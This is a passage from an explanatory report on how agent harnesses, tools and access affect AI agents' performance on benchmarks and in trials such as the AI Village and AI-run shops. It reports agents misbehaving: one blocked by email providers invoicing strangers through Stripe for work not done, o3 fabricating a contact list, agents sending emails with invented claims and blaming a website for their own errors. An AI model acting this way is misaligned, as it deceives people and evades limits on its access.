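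Wang and colleagues covered the widest range of harnesses. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks with three runs each, for 8,025 attempts. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in average scores, and no harness was best for every model and task. The harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how accurate it was on questions it answered in every harness.

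In this study, the harness's effect on Gemma4-26B depended on the task. When the model had to find a fact in a patient's long history, it succeeded 49% of the time in one harness and 77% in another. When it had to complete a longer workflow, such as screening hundreds of clinical trials for one patient, it succeeded at most 1% of the time in each of four harnesses. The longer workflows were far beyond this model, so changing the harness made almost no difference.

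### Do model rankings survive a change of harness?

People often compare models by their leaderboard scores, but each entry may use a different harness. Liu and colleagues found nine harnesses on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they solved between 33.6% and 63.4% of the tasks. Across all models with at least two harnesses, the typical range was 15.6 points. When someone resubmitted the same model and harness later, the typical range was 5.4 points, so noise and updates explain only part of the difference between harnesses.

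These entries don't come from a controlled experiment. A team that builds a better harness may also spend more effort on everything else, or choose the model that works best with its harness. Liu and colleagues therefore don't treat the ranges as effects of the harness. When they tried to separate the two factors, they found a range of 38 points for harnesses and 48 for models, which suggests that both matter and that neither matters far more than the other.

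Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked in October whether a ranking of models would hold up if someone changed the harness. They analysed almost 31,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. For each of the nine benchmarks in their main dataset they estimated a *reliability*, which in simplified form is

reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

The signal is the variance that reflects lasting differences between the things in the ranking, and the noise is any other variance that could change their order. A reliability of 1 would mean the ranking is perfectly repeatable.

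Reliability is between 0.94 and 0.99 when the ranking is of complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and harness, but drops to between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark, when the ranking is of the models themselves. It drops because an advantage that a model has in only one harness counts as noise unless the harness is part of what is being ranked.

To solve this, researchers would have to test each model in more harnesses rather than on more tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

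The study also gives the broadest answer so far to whether harnesses matter more than models. Across the nine benchmarks, harnesses and models were about equally likely to account for more of the lasting differences in performance. There was an 84% probability that harnesses differed more than models in which tasks they helped to solve. Changing the harness can therefore change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its average score much the same.

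A harness can also do so much of the work that the model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-collection test in which the harness retried failed requests, went through all the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no model scored 96.8. The scores were close partly because the grading rewarded the right format even when the data were invented. When the researchers left the decisions to the models and checked the data against the correct records, average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Ordinary software can therefore replace the model's judgement entirely in a routine job, and comparing models in such a harness will show no difference between them.

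### Do better models need less harness?

An early measurement suggested that training matters more than the harness. Aschenbrenner's example of unhobbling, a rise from 5% to nearly 40% on METR's agent tasks, came from a study that METR published in March 2024. The study compared successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, using a simple harness. OpenAI's further training raised the success rate by 26 percentage points. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a method that generated eight possible actions at each step and picked the most promising. Together, these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

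METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise an agent's abilities dramatically once a developer has trained the model well for agent work. But it is easy to lower them. Two well-known open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent with the same model. This resembles the later pattern, where replacing a poor harness helps a lot and switching between competent harnesses usually helps less.

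Very small models depend on the harness most. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models that run on a home computer, with checks that stop the agent from declaring a task finished when the required file is missing. A model with about two billion parameters scored 0.82 out of 1 in this harness, compared with 0.27 in the best of three rivals. In the rival harnesses, the model nearly always stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety. Wang and Huang were testing their own product, and the rivals were built for larger models, so the comparison favours Mingbird. But they also found that switching off five of the six kinds of check lowered the score by 0.15 on tasks that hadn't been used to design the harness, and that telling the model in the prompt to do the same checks didn't make up for it.

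Wang and Huang's explanation is that a large model supplies much of this control itself and will look for the missing file without a reminder. If so, the benefit of a harness should shrink as models improve, and some of the evidence fits. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores spanned 29.8 points across nine harnesses, while those of its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, spanned 19.8 points across eight. In Dan and colleagues' test, the choice of harness changed the weakest model's score by 7.5 points and the other two models' scores by less than 2.

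But percentage-point gains can understate a harness's effect when scores are near 100. Switching from Pi to OpenCode cut Inkling's failure rate from 15.9% to 8.4%, eliminating 47% of its failures. Kimi K3's failure rate fell from 4.0% to 2.3%, a 43% reduction. By this measure, the switch helped the stronger model almost as much, even though it gained only 1.7 points compared with Inkling's 7.5. GLM-5.3 gained nothing from the same switch, so a model's strength alone doesn't determine how much a harness helps.

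Suppose a better harness multiplies the odds of success by 1.65 on any task. A success rate of 50% would rise to 62%, a gain of 12 percentage points, while a rate of 95% would rise to only 97%, and a rate of 5% to 8%. So the gain in points should shrink as models master a fixed set of tasks, then grow again when people give those models harder work.

Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions once faulty attempts were excluded. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model gained at least as much from a better harness as the others did. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the plain loop used different tools, but it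 does count against the idea that harness effects simply disappear as models improve.

Stronger models can often work well with a simpler harness. The software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%, according to Zhang and colleagues. One company's experience with one agent is weak evidence, but the larger test also supports this conclusion. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well with only a command line as with a full set of editing and search tools, because a model that knows how to use a command line can search and edit with it. However, Kimi K3 was less efficient with only a command line, using twice as many tokens as it did in Pi.

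Zhang and colleagues take the contrary view that better models won't remove the need for a harness. They point out that the makers of Claude Code redesigned its parts as models improved rather than simply removing them. In their account, a better model makes fewer mistakes, but what happens after a mistake still depends on whether the harness detects it and reports it back. Guo and colleagues similarly expect training to move more planning, tool use and error recovery into the model, which they say will change the harness's job without eliminating it.

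This argument is convincing for permissions, records and independent checks, which must stay outside the model however good it is. It is less convincing for advice on how to plan or when to run the tests, because a model can learn both. A company may also keep a component out of caution, so its survival doesn't prove that it still helps much. There is better evidence in the gains that strong models still get from changes to the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.4's score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% after an automated process rewrote its harness.

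## Have AI agents built their own tools?

GPT-5.4 itself did the rewriting that raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2. This bears on the main objection to the access argument, which is that a capable model that lacked only tools should have made them already. Today's models write software well, and a harness is software, yet companies still pay engineers to build harnesses.

In online debates about whether language models can reason in general, critics have argued that a harness built for one job can make a weak model look capable until something unexpected happens, and that someone then has to write more harness for the next job. They think much of the economically valuable intelligence lies in building that structure without help. The usual reply is that a generally capable agent should be able to do this, but that the resulting system would still depend on many tools, just as good programmers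 use editors that someone else wrote.

So a model's use of tools doesn't count against it. The objection needs the factual claim that agents don't make tools, and the evidence for that differs between five kinds of tool-building:

- writing a script for one job and discarding it
- saving a tool and using it again
- rewriting the harness
- spending money on computing or data
- obtaining new accounts and permissions

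An agent with a command line can do the first two alone. It can rewrite a harness only if someone lets it edit the files, and it needs another party's consent for money and accounts.

### Scripts for a single job

Agents routinely write throwaway scripts, usually without being told to. In *AI is all about the tools (for now)*, a developer who posts as keepamovin describes agents that write short programs to make bulk changes to code. The developer calls these scripts blunt instruments, because even a leading model struggles to regroup the functions in a large file without a tool that can parse the code's structure.

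There is better evidence that models can manage with very few tools. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026), the source of the Terminal-Bench 2 result, started GPT-5.4 in a harness whose only tool was a command line. The model solved 69.7% of the 89 tasks, compared with 71.9% for Codex, 62.9% for a harness called Terminus-2 and 47.2% for OpenCode. When the installed programs couldn't do something a task needed, the model had to write code to do it. We can't tell from the score how often that happened, since standard commands are enough for many of the tasks.

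The benchmark's makers wrote these tasks and the tests that score them, and the researchers provided the computer. But the model itself decided when to write a script.

### Tools that an agent keeps

A tool that an agent saves can make up for a specific weakness. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) studied Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small model that often tried illegal moves in text-based games. They had it write programs to check its moves and revise them using the games' responses. After a few rounds, the programs blocked every illegal move in 145 games, and Flash then outperformed the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro. Flash also wrote programs that played 16 one-player games without any model choosing the moves. These programs earned a higher average reward than Gemini-2.5-Pro or GPT-5.2-High.

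*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools and skills (written instructions that an agent can load when needed) that agents write for themselves help more than notes alone. The agents played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which they must discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares how many actions the agent needs with how many a person needs. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions.

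| | Fixed harness | Agent writes notes | Agent writes notes, skills and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools that compared two frames of a game, linked the states they had visited, and marked routes. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 in the fixed harness and 100 with its own tools. On another, it scored 31.8 with notes alone and 5.5 when it could also write skills and tools. The extra freedom may have lowered that score, or the agent may have had bad luck.

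These agents built tools for one game at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can build up a set of tools that helps with later, different work. The researchers also chose the games and gave the agents functions for saving and loading skills, and the games provided constant feedback. A better model may not need the tools. Wang and colleagues say that the designers of the notes-only harness report perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.

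The gains were smaller in five longer games, such as running a theme park or a transport company for 12 hours. When the agents could revise their harness, Opus 4.8's average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8. Most of the revisions were notes rather than new tools. In the memory tests described earlier, agents' own notes rarely helped with ordinary coding. Games may suit self-made tools because an agent learns within a few moves whether a tool works.

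### How an agent rewrites a harness

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), researchers were already asking a model to design agents. The model read an archive of earlier designs, described a new one and wrote it as a single function in code. It reviewed the design twice to make sure it was new, then ran it on test problems and had up to five chances to repair errors. The researchers supplied ready-made functions for basic jobs such as calling a model.

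Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, let an agent rewrite much more of the code. Their search works as follows:

1. The researchers choose the tasks, the scoring rule, the model that will do the tasks and some existing harnesses to start from.
2. A coding agent, here Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through a folder that holds every earlier harness with its scores and complete logs.
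3. The agent works out why earlier attempts failed and writes one or more new harnesses.
4. The system checks that each new harness runs, tries it on the tasks and adds the results to the folder.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, typically for 20 rounds and about 60 harnesses. The researchers then test the best ones.

In symbols, the search tries to find

H* = arg max_H E[r(τ, x)]

where x is a task, τ is the log of the model's attempt at x in harness H, and r is the score. The model stays the same throughout.

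The search is effective because the agent can read the complete logs. In text classification, the typical harness scored 50.0% when the agent could read the logs, 34.6% when it saw only code and scores, and 34.9% when it saw code, scores and summaries of the logs. In a search on Terminal-Bench 2, the first two harnesses did worse than their predecessors. The agent noticed that both combined a structural change with a new prompt, suspected the prompt, and tested the structural changes separately. It later settled on a safer addition, which produced the best harness of that run.

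The resulting harness for text classification scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed one. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2%. A harness for olympiad mathematics, which looks up similar solved problems, raised five models' average accuracy on new problems from 34.1% to 38.8%. Lee and colleagues think this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. This suggests that lack of skill was part of the reason older models did not rewrite their harnesses.

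Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 predict which tasks each change should fix and which it might break. The system undid changes that the next round's results didn't support. The search took ten rounds and about 32 hours. GPT-5.4 was much better at predicting benefits than harm. It named 51% of the tasks that started to succeed, about five times as many as random guesses would have, but only 11% of those that started to fail, about twice as many as random guesses would have.

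The finished harness contained a 1,364-line command-line tool and a memory of 12 lessons about unusual cases. When each part was added alone to the original harness, the memory raised the score to 75.3%, the tool raised it to 73.0%, and the new general instructions lowered it to 67.4%. A helper agent had collected a few skills from public coding agents at the start, so GPT-5.4 didn't invent everything itself.

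### Do the rewritten harnesses work on new tasks?

The rise from 69.7% to 77.0% overstates the improvement, because Lin and colleagues searched and measured on the same 89 tasks. The winning harness may be fitted to the quirks of those tasks, or it may have scored highest by luck. If ten harnesses are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer will be about 3 points too high on average. When the researchers tried the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks, compared with 75.2% for the original. It solved only two more tasks, though it also used 12% fewer tokens.

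Wang and colleagues repeated the search on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best harness on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. Across three models, the average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the search. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. The search was also half as long as the original and left out the helper agent that looked for skills elsewhere. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the rewritten harness was better in general.

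They also compared rewriting the harness with trying again. When the models had no tests, making five independent attempts and picking the best raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while spending the same budget on improving the harness lowered it to 67.4%. When test results were available, at least one of the five attempts succeeded on 82% of tasks if the attempts were independent, 87% if each built on the last, and 79% if the agent kept rewriting the harness instead. This comparison somewhat understates the value of harness search, because a company pays for a good harness once but pays for extra attempts on every task.

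Other experiments did find gains on new tasks. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models improved their own harnesses without help from engineers or stronger models, and each then scored higher on unseen tasks from all three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench. These models were weaker and started from a minimal harness, so they had more room to improve.

The most detailed test of this kind is *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which asked nine models to improve a harness for a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 160 practice tasks, and then scored the results on 448 new ones. The original harness had only a command line and a way to submit an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best overall result. The last column shows three human-made harnesses, one for each type of work, whereas Sol had to write a single harness for all three types.

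| | Original harness | Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | Human-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General tasks | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| **Overall** | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

Most of the gain came from adding search. The original harness had no search tool, so Sol wrote one, along with a program that extracts the useful text from web pages. The overall score averages five benchmarks, two of which test search, so search contributed 32.8 × 2/5, or about 13 of the 16.6 points. In this case, an agent met the objection's standard by making the tool it lacked.

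Office work improved much less. Sol's harness included instructions for the smaller model to record the source of each figure, recalculate important values, and reopen finished files to inspect them, but this added only 3.2 points. The harnesses built by two of the nine models made office work slightly worse. Huang and colleagues think that the agents failed to discover the specialised procedures such work needs. On general tasks, Sol's harness led the human-made one by two tasks out of 64, in a single run.

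The experiment favours harness search in one way, because the researchers kept only tasks on which better harnesses had tended to score higher. But the search often cost little. DeepSeek V4 Pro raised the overall score by 9.4 points for less than a dollar, though Sol's search cost more than $500. Models can also improve the harnesses they run in. When GLM-5.2 rewrote its own, the score rose from 38.0 to 48.4.

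In all these searches, people decided what to improve, and the agent could use a benchmark to check whether it had succeeded. An agent at work in a company would have to identify its harness as the problem and find its own way to measure an improvement. On Terminal-Bench, the models did poorly without a reliable score. When GPT-5.4 had to judge its own attempts, harness search lowered its success rate from 75.3% to 69.7%.

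### Building a harness from nothing

By November 2026, an agent could write a coding harness as good as a leading commercial one, at least for a narrow set of tasks. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six jobs in AI development, from training a language model to running a cluster of computers. In one, the agent had six hours to build a harness for fixing bugs and writing *kernels*, the small programs that run on graphics chips. It could use only Python's standard library and had no internet access, so it couldn't download an existing harness. The researchers compared its harness with Claude Code.

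Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system in all six jobs. It scored 1.25 on the researchers' overall index, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60, so this ability is recent and still rare. Opus 5.5 was working inside Claude Code, so it had a good harness while it built another. It also built for two kinds of task with a known score, whereas Claude Code has to serve many kinds of user.

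*Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) cites a system that reached 95.3% on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench by improving the harness, so 77.0% is well below what systems can now reach.

AI also writes a large share of the code at the companies that make agents. METR (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model led to an eightfold increase in the lines of code staff merged. This figure covers the company's code in general, not its agent software specifically, and METR warns that lines of code are a poor measure of research output. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". The article adds that people still set the goals, design the experiments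 and decide which changes count as progress. In Singularity-Bench, an agent took over much of the design, but people still wrote the objective and the scoring rule.

### Spending money on computing and data

An agent can also buy what it can't write. FrontierML, a benchmark that Induction Labs published in October 2026, tests whether agents can use money well. It has 21 machine-learning tasks, such as training a model to generate screenshots (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 481*). The agent gets a description of the task, a few sample problems, 12 hours on an ordinary computer and a wallet with $10, $50 or $200 to spend on training data and computing. It then submits a working model, which the benchmark scores on a large hidden test.

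EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) gives the scores for the middle budget, and Clark gives those for a human researcher.

| | $10 | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | – | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 |

Opus 5.5 gained about 3 points each time its budget doubled, compared with about 2.3 for the human researcher and about 1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It gained 7.0 points between $10 and $50, which is 2.3 doublings, and 6.4 points between $50 and $200, which is two. However, it needed $200 to do slightly better than the researcher did with $10.

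In 28% of the attempts, the agents added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained one from scratch, rather than only paying to use someone else's. For the screenshot task, the best agent adapted an image generator, while other successful agents had a language model write a program that drew the picture.

Clark calls this subcontracting, but the agents didn't have to find or negotiate with anyone. Induction Labs set the tasks, funded the wallet and provided access to the sellers. According to EconoTimes, the agents couldn't hire people, although the company may add that option later.

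METR found a much lower limit on useful spending when agents had to improve something that experts had already refined. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and started six agents from a record of about 86 seconds. METR then estimated each agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement, and above which the humans would achieve more for the same money.

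METR estimated, mainly from interviews with two contributors, that a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which corresponds to an improvement of at most 1.2%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements.

These agents were a generation older than Opus 5.5, and METR thinks its harness wasted money by running too many experiments. The task was also harder, because Singularity-Bench compared Opus 5.5 with general-purpose systems and published recipes, while the speedrun record is the result of many people competing to cut a few seconds. An agent may be able to build a good tool from scratch but still struggle to improve one that specialists have spent years on.

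Both tests gave agents a precise target. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test without one, in which seven leading models each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. They had spent only about $360 of their combined $2,100 on real-world transactions, and most of them had chosen to sleep for much of the time. Few people could build a business in three days with $300 either, so the result is weak evidence about the models' skill. But it shows that an agent with money and a computer won't necessarily invest in better tools.

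### New accounts and permissions

There is little evidence of agents properly obtaining access that nobody had arranged for them. In the closest case from the business experiment, email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it used the payment service Stripe to send strangers invoices for work it hadn't done. The agent had found another way to reach people, but this kind of initiative makes companies restrict access.

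Researchers usually treat extra access as cheating. Lin and colleagues prevented GPT-5.4 from editing the scoring program, switching to another model or raising its own computing budget, since any of these could have raised the score without improving the harness. Zhou and colleagues blocked the internet and tested their benchmark against many kinds of attack, because a capable agent might read the hidden tests or call another agent for help. If an agent had obtained new permissions in these experiments, it would have failed or the researchers would have thrown out its result.

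Developers also train agents not to take access they haven't been given, which is partly why there are few examples of agents building their own tools. An agent that needs a mailbox has to ask for one, and in the experiments with incomplete briefs, most agents didn't ask often enough.

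## What happens when agents are given real accounts and workplace tools?

If access is the main thing agents lack, an agent with a mailbox, a code repository and a project tracker should be able to do much of ordinary office work. Several groups have tested this, first in simulated companies and then with real money and strangers.

### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm. The agent gets a browser, a code editor, a command line and four internal websites: GitLab for code and wiki pages, ownCloud for shared documents, Plane for tracking tasks and RocketChat for messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the other employees, each with a name, a role and responsibilities. The 175 tasks range from programming to finance and personnel work, and a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint.

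In the first version of the harness, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks. The researchers later added Gemini 2.5 Pro with a newer version, and it completed 30.3% at about $4 per task. That is the paper's latest score, and the model is now several generations old. Scores also depended on the harness. GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks in one harness and 4.0% in another, which passed all web browsing to a helper agent that kept running out of steps.

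These agents failed most of the tasks although they had all the accounts they needed. They did worst on tasks that involved chat or ownCloud. One agent got stuck because it couldn't close a welcome pop-up on ownCloud's site. Another asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, received a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. A third couldn't find the right person in the chat, so it renamed a different user. The agents did better at programming than at administration or finance, although most people find programming harder than filling in a spreadsheet. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because models train on a lot of public code, while companies keep their administrative records private.

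### Workflows across 47 applications

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), developed at Zapier, a company that connects business software, tests agents in 47 simulated applications, including customer databases, mailboxes, calendars and spreadsheets. The agent has one tool that searches the descriptions of about 500 operations and another that carries an operation out, so it doesn't have to click through websites. It receives a single request and can't ask questions. A program then inspects the records the agent leaves behind, and a task with any mistake counts as a failure.

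In one example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. Three customers have almost the same name. The exchange rate and the customer's tier each appear twice, and only the newer entries are correct. At the newer rate, the €120,000 deal is worth $156,000. The agent has to find the email with the rules on whom to notify. Those rules require a second notice if the customer has an urgent support case, and the only such case is on its parent company's record. The agent fails if it misses either notice or writes to a team that shouldn't hear about the deal.

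In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. Shepard and Salimans also tried two easier sets of tools. One consisted of Zapier's own actions, which are probably easier for a model to understand than the raw interfaces, and the other contained only the actions the task needed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| | Standard tools | Zapier's actions | Only the needed actions |
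|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6 | 12.8 | 14.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The easiest tools raised Gemini's score by half without any change to the model, but Gemini still failed about six tasks in seven. A hint sheet that listed which operations to use and gave clues about what to enter, without the actual values, helped far more. With it, even small models completed about 80 to 100% of the tasks. So the models could carry out the steps, and failed mostly because they didn't work out which steps to take. Whoever writes such a sheet has already done much of the thinking a company would want from the agent.

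Better models have since raised the scores much more than better tools did. LLM Stats' *AutomationBench* lists 17.4% for Claude Fable 5 in June. By early December, the best scores on Zapier's leaderboard were 68% in marketing and operations, 65% in finance, 59% in sales, 46% in support and 43% in personnel work. Google's Gemini 4 models led every category except personnel work. The best scores average about 58%, so no single model can have scored higher than that overall. The agents still had only the two standard tools. Some of the rise may be specific to this test, because developers can train on its 600 public tasks and Zapier has updated the benchmark since April.

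In many of the remaining failures, the agent completes most of the task. In Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, an independent version that gives partial credit, the top models meet 94% of the individual objectives. If a task had six objectives and the agent had an independent 94% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all six only 69% of the time (0.94⁶). A person who has to find the one wrong entry may save little time by using the agent.

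### The AI Village

Simulated colleagues can't show how strangers react to an agent. The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage has run since April 2025, gives each agent a Linux computer, a Google account with Gmail, a code-sharing account and a group chat with the other agents. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers set a new goal most weeks and then send perhaps one to four more messages. Most agents work by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. After about 40 actions, an agent writes notes on what to remember and starts a new session with only those notes and recent events. The Village began with four agents and had 27 by the time Kozobarich described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

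The agents first raised about $2,000 for charity, which was their assigned goal. They then brought 23 people to a park in San Francisco to hear a story the agents had written. Viewers could join the group chat and help with both projects. The agents later sold about $200 of merchandise, and the organisers closed the chat to the public partway through that project. With no people in the chat, the agents recruited 39 volunteers for an experiment, though it had no control group. One agent also gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week.

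The AI Village team's review of 2025 describes several failures. OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and convinced the other agents that it existed, and each of them lost more than eight hours as a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place, but it blamed the website and published a plea for help. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote their projects, most of them with invented claims about partnerships or users. Only a few dozen arrived, because the other addresses didn't exist.

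Newer models did better in almost the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches in a chess tournament and built 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 8 matches and built 8 exhibits. Both agents had the same accounts, so the model probably explains most of the difference. Adding agents helped less than using a newer model. In a few trials, one agent working alone on a Village goal was typically about as effective as the whole group.

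However, more capable models raised less money when the organisers repeated the fundraiser in 2026. The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier total. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, since viewers had given most of the money the year before. The new agents made websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they advertised mostly to other AI agents. On one blogging platform for agents, Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, the agents also learned late that the benchmark they had set themselves was eight times higher than they thought.

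The two fundraisers are not a fair comparison of the models, because the 2025 agents had an audience in their chat that could advise them and donate, while the 2026 agents needed approval before they could write to a stranger. This supports part of the access argument, since contact with people seems to have helped the agents more than a year of progress in models did. But nobody can give an agent an interested audience the way they can give it a mailbox.

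Critics online say the Village understates what its models can do. They see far fewer of these mistakes in Claude Code, which has had much more engineering than a small nonprofit can afford. Others reply that models are better at coding than at operating websites, so the comparison is weak evidence about the harness. Binksmith describes a direct test in which a second copy of Opus 4.5 joined the Village in a harness based on Claude Code. Over four months, the organisers noticed no major difference between the two copies.

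That is a good answer to the claim that the Village's harness is unusually poor. It doesn't show that the models were near their limit, because neither harness was designed for fundraising or events, and a general impression of two agents could miss a moderate difference between them. The organisers accept that specialised tools would help with particular jobs. For example, an agent may struggle with Gmail's website but be able to send email through a direct connection.

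### From a fridge to a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also write emails to wholesalers, but these went only to Andon Labs. Its job was to choose the stock, set the prices and make a profit.

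Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of Claudius's customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. Anthropic thought many of these mistakes very likely happened because Claudius needed more scaffolding, meaning more careful prompts and business tools that were easier to use.

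The second round tested this. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius received a customer database, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. A second agent became its chief executive, and a third designed merchandise. Weeks with losses largely disappeared.

Anthropic had also switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had changed the instructions, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the tools and how much from the models. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. The AI chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved about eight requests for lenient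 treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds.

The new tools gave Claudius facts it had lacked, such as the cost of its stock, but they didn't make it less gullible. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee mentioned that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported theft, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system, and they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

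In 2026, Andon Labs went much further. It rented a shop in San Francisco for three years and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, a phone line, email and security cameras, with instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock and hired staff. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the shop had made sales but no profit by August. In September, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was losing money but its employees were satisfied. Many new shops lose money under human managers too, and nobody ran a second shop for comparison. Still, Luna had nearly everything that an agent needs according to the access argument.

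### Agents that represent one person

In 2026, people also began to give personal agents access to their own mailboxes and messages. Such an agent writes in its owner's name, so its mistakes look like the owner's. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a project, unrelated to the AI Village, in which agents represented the residents of a community and looked for people the residents should meet. A matching system found 9,688 possible connections and proposed 572, and people accepted 147 of those and began to chat. The agents also made up personal details.

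About a quarter of the suggestions led to a conversation, which is respectable for introductions that took the residents almost no effort. The number of worthwhile conversations is unknown. Residents could turn down a bad introduction before it did any harm, whereas a false detail might already have reached someone else.

### Four kinds of failure

The failures in these trials have different causes, and more access would fix only some of them. It helps to identify the smallest change that would have prevented each one.

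An agent with *missing access* needs a permission or an account. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent in AI Village, spent two days trying to build a simple email program while every way of connecting to the mailbox failed. AI Village's *Season 1 Recap* says Reddit suspended another agent for being a bot. AI Digest also reported that when the agents tried to create a popular puzzle game, they spent most of the first 11 days on publishing errors and login problems.

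With a *clumsy interface*, the agent has permission to use the software but can't operate it reliably. The ownCloud pop-up and Gemini's two weeks of misclicks are examples. Better tools can fix this with little effort. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't see images, so the organisers gave it a command line and a script for Gmail, and Binksmith writes that the model manages pretty well.

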